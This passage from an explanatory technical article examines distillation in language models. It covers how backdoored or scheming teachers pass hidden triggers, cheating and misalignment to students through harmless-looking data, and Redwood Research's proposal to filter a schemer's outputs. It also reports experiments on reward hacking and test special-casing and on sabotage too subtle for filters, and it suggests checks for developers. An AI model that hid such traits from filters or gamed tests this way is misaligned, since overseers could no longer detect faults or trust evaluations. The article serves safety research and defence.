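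The effect on length and repetition is better established than the effect on accuracy. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems and the team drew four responses to each, so one correct response adds about 0.8 percentage points. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the rise from 3.3% to 8.3% on the 2024 set is six more correct responses out of 120.

Ignoring overlong responses is also a narrow remedy. One high-scoring response from the untrained student repeated the same meaningless string more than 2,000 times but stopped after 6,465 tokens, so a check for the length limit would not have caught it.

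### Filtering the teacher's scores by outcome

When developers can check final answers, they can filter on correctness instead. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, compute $G$, the average of $A_t$ over a response. Training makes the response more probable overall if $G$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Their method, reward-aligned filtering, keeps correct responses only if $G\geq0$ and wrong ones only if $G\leq0$. It doesn't change the teacher's token-by-token scores on the responses it keeps.

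The table gives average accuracy over seven maths tests or three coding tests.

| Student and subject | Untrained | Plain on-policy distillation | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 21.8% | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | 26.3% | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths | 60.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, code | 15.8% | 55.0% | 59.0% |

Filtering reuses scores that distillation computes anyway, so it lengthened a training run only from 4.38 to 4.48 hours. It dropped an average of 49% of responses for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen student and 68% for the DeepSeek student.

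Most of these must have been correct responses. For the Qwen student, $G$ was negative 94% of the time, so wrong responses with a positive $G$ can account for at most 6 of the 49 percentage points. The other 43 or so were correct responses that plain distillation would have made less probable, and preventing this was the filter's main effect, at least by number of responses.

When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter student only on the responses that the filter would drop, it still reached 43.4%, just under the 44.3% from plain distillation. The teacher's scores for individual tokens can evidently be useful even when their average discourages a correct response or encourages a wrong one. Dropping only the discouraged correct responses gave 45.3%, and dropping only the encouraged wrong ones gave 45.8%. These two gains add up to less than half of the gain from dropping both, and the team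 doesn't explain why.

The filter needs a reliable check of the final answer, which limits it to tasks like maths and programming. If the gullible rater did the checking, the filter would protect the flattering answers that the teacher was right to discourage. Developers with such a check could also use it to train the student directly by reinforcement learning. Gan and colleagues compared their filter only with other forms of on-policy distillation, so it is unclear how much the teacher adds over reinforcement learning alone.

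### Signs of trouble

The most useful test takes place before training. Developers can have the teacher score a few hundred of the student's responses, then read the top and bottom tenths or check their answers. If the top tenth is no better than the bottom, training will probably make the student worse or waste computation. The test also works for tasks without checkable answers, as long as a person or a better judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

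Useful measures to plot during on-policy distillation are response length, the share of responses that reach the length limit, repetition, and similarity between responses to the same prompt. Similarity rose in both of Cui's runs, but much more sharply in the one that collapsed. Accuracy also rose in both, so it can mislead on its own.

With DPO, the warning sign is a fall in the probability of the preferred answers. In Fisch's experiments, the reversed KL penalty reduced this fall. Distillation from a reward model still needs to be checked against a gold score, because a policy can match a bad reward model perfectly.

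### Scoring the student's responses or copying the teacher's

On-policy distillation suits a student that already gives good responses some of the time. In Cui's successful runs, it made correct answers more frequent but did not help the student solve new problems. The team drew 256 responses to each of 90 problems and found a few problems that only the trained student had solved. None of these remained after the team drew more samples from the untrained student and checked the reasoning by hand. Only the untrained student got extra attempts, so the search was one-sided, but its result is consistent with the earlier finding that selection can only amplify what a policy already does.

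Copying is better when the student lacks an ability or mostly writes badly. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a teacher's solutions extended what a student could solve. Copying also avoids the problem of the poor judge, because the student trains only on text that the teacher would write. Its drawback is the mismatch that on-policy distillation was meant to fix. The run that started from a fine-tuned student suggests training the student to copy first, so that it writes sensibly, and then training it on the teacher's scores.

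On-policy distillation is a poor choice when developers doubt the teacher's honesty. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a teacher to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. When some of the training prompts contained the trigger, a clean student learned the same hidden behaviour. The student also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Limiting the size of the teacher's scores delayed the transfer in some runs but did not reliably prevent it.

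## Retraining a clean model on a finished model's outputs

On-policy distillation can pass a teacher's hidden faults to a clean student, but some researchers want to use distillation to train a student without them. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a method in which developers first train a capable model with whatever imperfect reward works best. They have it write responses to chosen tasks, remove the responses that contain exploits, and use the rest to train an earlier model that they trust. Users never interact with the capable model, which only supplies examples.

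### The proposal

In the main case, the trusted model is the *base model*, the text predictor that reinforcement learning started from. The plan assumes this model has no harmful goals of its own, which Redwood Research considers a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than today's.

In the post's example, a model's training tasks reward so much cheating that it becomes a *schemer*, a model that pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. A little extra training might stop it from cheating on some tasks, even if it remains a schemer. Developers would then collect its responses on those tasks and filter out any remaining cheating. If the cheating caused the scheming, a fresh copy of the base model trained only on the honest solutions might not become a schemer.

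Developers may have reason to filter after reinforcement learning rather than during it, because a large share of the responses during training may mix exploits with good work, and a model that trains without them learns less. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model towards whatever the filter misses, as it did with the lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

The filter is applied after the finished model's training is over, so that training can't teach the model to evade it. Suppose 20% of the model's responses contain an exploit, and the filter removes 95% of those along with 5% of the honest responses. Responses with exploits then make up 1.3% of the remainder, and no later step rewards the student for finding more exploits.

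This works only if the model wasn't trained against the filter. If developers used the same filter to compute the reward, the model has had a whole training run to learn what gets past it, and the 95% may no longer hold. Generating many responses and keeping the one with the best filter score would also reintroduce the search.

The method takes little compute because the student has an example to copy at every token, whereas reinforcement learning had to find good responses by trial and error. Redwood Research thinks that copying the results of reinforcement learning back into the base model takes very little compute compared with the original run, though its post gives no measurements. Developers could therefore repeat the process with different data, as long as they can tell whether it worked. Replacing the base model as well would take more compute. Redwood Research is unsure whether developers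 could match GPT-4.5's base model with a fifth of the original compute.

### Ways it could fail

The post lists several ways the student could end up with the same problems. Some bad responses may be too subtle for the filter, such as research the model has quietly sabotaged or examples it wrote to corrupt the student. Even if every response is harmless, the whole collection may contain so much information about the model that the student develops a similar internal structure, with the same faults. The problems may also have a cause other than the exploits. If training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer, the student will become one too, and Redwood Research considers that case close to hopeless.

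More speculatively, the post suggests that the student might imitate a range of agents that could all have written the responses, instead of becoming one agent with one plan. Some of those agents would have worse plans, which developers could catch. Developers could also label the capable model's responses "Potentially misaligned AI:" and those of a weaker, trusted model "Fully aligned AI:", then do a small amount of reinforcement learning under the second label. However, this last step could reward the student for acting like the schemer it has learned to imitate.

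Good examples also can't prevent the flaws that learning itself introduces. Christiano accepts this limit for his own schemes. He expects that a network distilled from an overseer's judgements, like an ordinary image classifier, will be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it.

### Traits that travel through unrelated data

The best-studied of these risks is that harmless responses can pass a trait from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning*. They told a model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a second copy of the same base model on the numbers. The copy also came to prefer owls. They got similar results when misaligned models taught students through numbers, code or written reasoning. But the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a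 different base.

A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared base matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher's training shifts its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On some unrelated input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher, its weights move by

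$$\eta J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\geq 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's overall change, whatever the input is about. If $\Delta$ came from one small step of training to like owls, the student's step makes it like owls more, or at worst leaves it as it was.

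This doesn't guarantee that every trait will transfer. For example, if a model has two weights, $\Delta=(0.3,-0.1)$, and the unrelated output is the sum of the weights, then with $\eta=1$ the student moves by $(0.2,0.2)$. A behaviour that depends on the first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, while one that depends on the second moves in the opposite direction. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different, and the argument no longer applies.

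Cheating can transfer in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task in which a model can beat the opposing engine only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. They made a Qwen model cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and had it produce 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered model, or from one altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3%.

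Conditional behaviour can transfer as well. The team trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of those with a man's name, so a test without the trigger would have missed the behaviour.

Filtering the content could not have prevented this, because nothing was wrong with the numbers. But the students in both experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than text alone. In another of the team's experiments, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while those of a student trained only on the text explained none.

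### How different the student has to be

Choosing a student with a different base model weakens the transfer but doesn't reliably stop it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal, trained other models on number sequences the first models generated, and measured how likely these students were to name that animal, using many training settings. The table shows how often a student beat every control student, and the typical rise in probability when it did.

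| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even when starting weights and data order both differed, the largest rise was 61.1 points, so a low median offers only limited reassurance. However, the percentages cover a wide range of settings, many of which a developer would never use.

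*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction for any of the three animals it tested. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%. With more data, however, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred a trait from a Qwen model to a Gemma model in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They told the Qwen model that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its outputs. After training on 100,000 of those outputs, the Gemma model ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

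These results pose a problem for the proposal. The original base model is the student that needs the least training because it is closest to the finished model, but that closeness also makes it the most likely to pick up hidden traits.

### The teacher's part and the data's part

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing the proposal. They fine-tuned chat models to give bad answers in one narrow setting, such as medical advice, and used these models as teachers. The students started as the original chat models, without this fine-tuning. The teachers answered benign prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed misaligned answers, using a stricter standard than in the final evaluation.

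The table shows how often the Llama 3.1 8B students later gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% for the untrained student and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training method | Questions on many topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

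The first row is the closest to Redwood Research's plan, and the filter clearly didn't prevent the bad result. Part of the 57.6% may come from slightly bad advice that the filter let through. That explanation is less plausible for the maths problems, which leave little room for bad advice, yet their rate was still nearly four times that of the untrained student. The maths set was also more than six times as large, so its lower rates are not due to a shortage of examples.

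Filtering the student's own text worked no better. In on-policy distillation with another model, Qwen3-14B, the team removed misaligned responses before each update and kept the remaining 80–85%. After three passes, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

When a student is trained to match a teacher's probabilities, a different model can write the text. This let Askin and colleagues separate the teacher's influence from the data's. One teacher had learned to give bad answers as a medical tutor, and another to write bad sports summaries. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers.

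| Teacher that scored the text | Model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical tutor | Bad medical tutor | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| Bad medical tutor | Bad sports summariser | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Bad sports summariser | Bad medical tutor | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Bad sports summariser | Bad sports summariser | 8.5% | 16.4% |

The whole pattern changed when the team swapped the teacher, but changed little when it swapped the writer. The team concludes that the teacher determines which faults the student picks up and the data determines how strongly. Its tests with maths problems support the conclusion about the data. The student's rate rose to 21.8% even when the text was the textbook solutions, none of it written by the teacher.

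The effect also works in reverse. Training misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher brought them back close to their original behaviour under all three methods, without filtering. Developers may therefore gain more from correcting the finished model before it writes the examples than from filtering the examples more strictly afterwards. It is less certain that a model that has only stopped showing a fault counts as a well-behaved teacher, because the teachers in this test had never had the fault.

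### More examples make hidden traits clearer

Redwood Research expects that the student may need a huge number of responses to learn everything useful. Dong and colleagues tested how this number affects the hidden traits a student picks up. They gave each teacher a preference for one of 16 animals and trained students on the teachers' number sequences. The intended animal stood out from all the others in only 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 sequences, but in 14 with 40,000. Students trained on small datasets sometimes preferred a related animal, so a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions.

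When the team fixed the amount of training at 60,000 rows, the preference became stronger as more of those rows were distinct, so repetition doesn't explain the effect.

In another test, the teacher had instructions to be evil but still wrote only numbers. The team trained students on those numbers, asked them 300 open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted the unsafe answers.

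| Training data | Unsafe according to AI judges | Unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from an ordinary teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

On a standard set of harmful requests, these students were about as likely as before to begin with a refusal. A developer who tested only refusals would have passed all of them. A small trial run can also mislead, because a trait that is invisible with 1,000 examples may be obvious at full scale.

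### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

The examples can also contain visible bad behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. With a system prompt to pass the tests at any cost, it hacked 28% of the time.

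The experimenters then built a training set without hacks. They drew ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with an AI judge and by hand. The manual check caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed, leaving 146 honest solutions. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

The trained model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters kept the prompt during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest examples.

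The reasoning before each solution probably explains this. Half of the reasoning texts contained a mention of the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that a test was wrong. The model had learned to think about passing tests without being told to, and sometimes acted on those thoughts.

Subliminal learning may have added to the effect, but it can't be the whole cause, because the same 146 solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than training on solutions with the original prompt did. Training on the final code alone would show how much the reasoning matters, but the experimenters had not tried it.

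They also reported that training on their honest examples caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A reader pointed out that this comparison is unfair because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack only when asked.

The result matters for the proposal because a model that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning may produce reasoning about cheating even when its final answer is honest. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep that reasoning in the training data.

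### When distillation did remove something

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They wanted to remove an ability so thoroughly that further training could not quickly bring it back. In one experiment, they started with a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and tried to remove its ability in Korean.

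They first trained an ideal teacher on English alone, then trained two students, the bilingual model and a network with random weights, to match its probabilities. Both students behaved almost exactly like the teacher afterwards. But when the team trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the random network learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

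The first student no longer showed any ability in Korean, but its weights still held most of what that ability requires. A model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what its weights contain.

Developers rarely have an ideal teacher, so the team made teachers with existing unlearning methods, which suppress an ability through brief extra training. One such method trains the model to make its predictions on Korean text as uncertain as possible while preserving its English. The unlearned models quickly relearned the suppressed ability, but randomly initialised networks distilled from them relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

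The student's resistance to relearning still depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the aim was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while another left 62% and 6.8%. Students of the second teacher were less resistant to relearning.

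The most obvious difference from the subliminal-learning experiments is that the student starts as a random network. It shares no weights with its teacher, so the argument about $J$ and $\Delta$ doesn't apply, and it has no knowledge of Korean to recover.

Another difference is that Lee's teachers no longer showed the unwanted ability, whereas the misaligned teachers in the other experiments still had their fault but were not given tasks that would reveal it. Knowing a language also requires a great deal of information, while a tendency to cheat may need only a small shift in a model that already knows how to cheat. The untrained chess model, for example, already cheated in about one game in nine.

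That last difference is one of degree, because abilities can transfer when the teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, although it was trained only on the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

A random start is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and letting distillation repair it. They replaced its weights $\theta$ with

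$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

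When used to remove weapons-related knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge scores by 4.88%. The team thinks it used too little data to repair the model. The experiments removed only abilities, so it is still unknown whether such damage would also block a hidden preference or a habit of cheating.

### Using a student to examine its teacher

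If students pick up traits that nobody can see in the data, developers can train a student to find out what its teacher is like. They would train one copy of the base model on the finished model's responses and another on a trusted model's responses to the same prompts, then compare the two. Dong and colleagues describe a large generated dataset as a higher-resolution probe of the teacher. In their experiment with the evil teacher, the two figures compared were 33.7% and 2.0%, even though the teacher had written only numbers.

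The test works best when the student starts from the teacher's base model and trains on the teacher's full probabilities for as many examples as possible. These conditions also make distillation risky as a cure, so if the student shows no sign of the trait, that is encouraging for a student trained more cautiously. But the teacher may still have the trait, because students usually acquire only part of a trait and developers may not ask the right questions.

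One way to decide what to ask is to look at how the student's weights changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits by comparing the student's weight update with directions that stand for particular words in the base model. This method doesn't need the training data or a second trained model to interpret the weights.

Redwood Research suggests questioning the student while it trains, in case some of the responses contain sabotage too subtle for people to notice. At first the student doesn't understand the sabotage. By the end of training it may understand, but have become a schemer that lies about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands and would still tell the truth. Developers could lengthen this period by training on the most suspicious responses last. They could also train the student to be honest about what it has just learned,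 and ask the questions in a different format from the responses.

This removes only the danger that the student is lying on purpose. The student could still answer by predicting what a person would believe, like the human simulator described earlier. If it does point to a sabotaged response, developers can check that response themselves, and evidence they can check is also the most likely to persuade sceptics.

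Because distillation takes little compute, developers can also repeat it without some of the data. If a student trained on all the responses cheats, but one trained without the programming tasks doesn't, those tasks are the likely source of the cheating.

### Choices for a developer

The choice of starting model matters most. The original base model is a reasonable choice if the budget is small and the worry is about exploits that a filter can recognise. A separately pretrained model is safer if the worry is about hidden goals, provided it is capable enough and developers have grounds to trust it. Starting from random weights has the best evidence for removing abilities, but it costs nearly as much as training a new model.

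Training tasks should be as narrow as the needed abilities allow. Maths problems transferred less than half as much misalignment as open questions. Hidden traits are also less likely to emerge when the student trains on fewer examples. Developers who suspect such traits should also train the student on text rather than on the teacher's probabilities.

The finished model's prompt should discourage exploits at least as firmly as the prompt used to train the student. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* found that several kinds of misbehaviour became less common when the first prompt discouraged them more than the second. The opposite contrast, as in the experiment with perfect labels, strongly encouraged them.

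The filter should have played no part in the finished model's training, and it should check the reasoning as well as the answer. People should then read a random sample of the responses it accepts. If they find no exploits in 500 responses, the true share of accepted responses that contain exploits is probably below 0.6%, not counting exploits the readers can't recognise.

Once the student has trained on the full dataset, developers should compare it with its own starting model and with a control student trained on a trusted model's responses. The tests should include tasks that reward cheating, open-ended questions, and any triggers the developers can think of. As a last check, developers can train copies of all three models on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour. If the student learns it much faster than the other two, distillation has probably hidden the behaviour without removing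 it.
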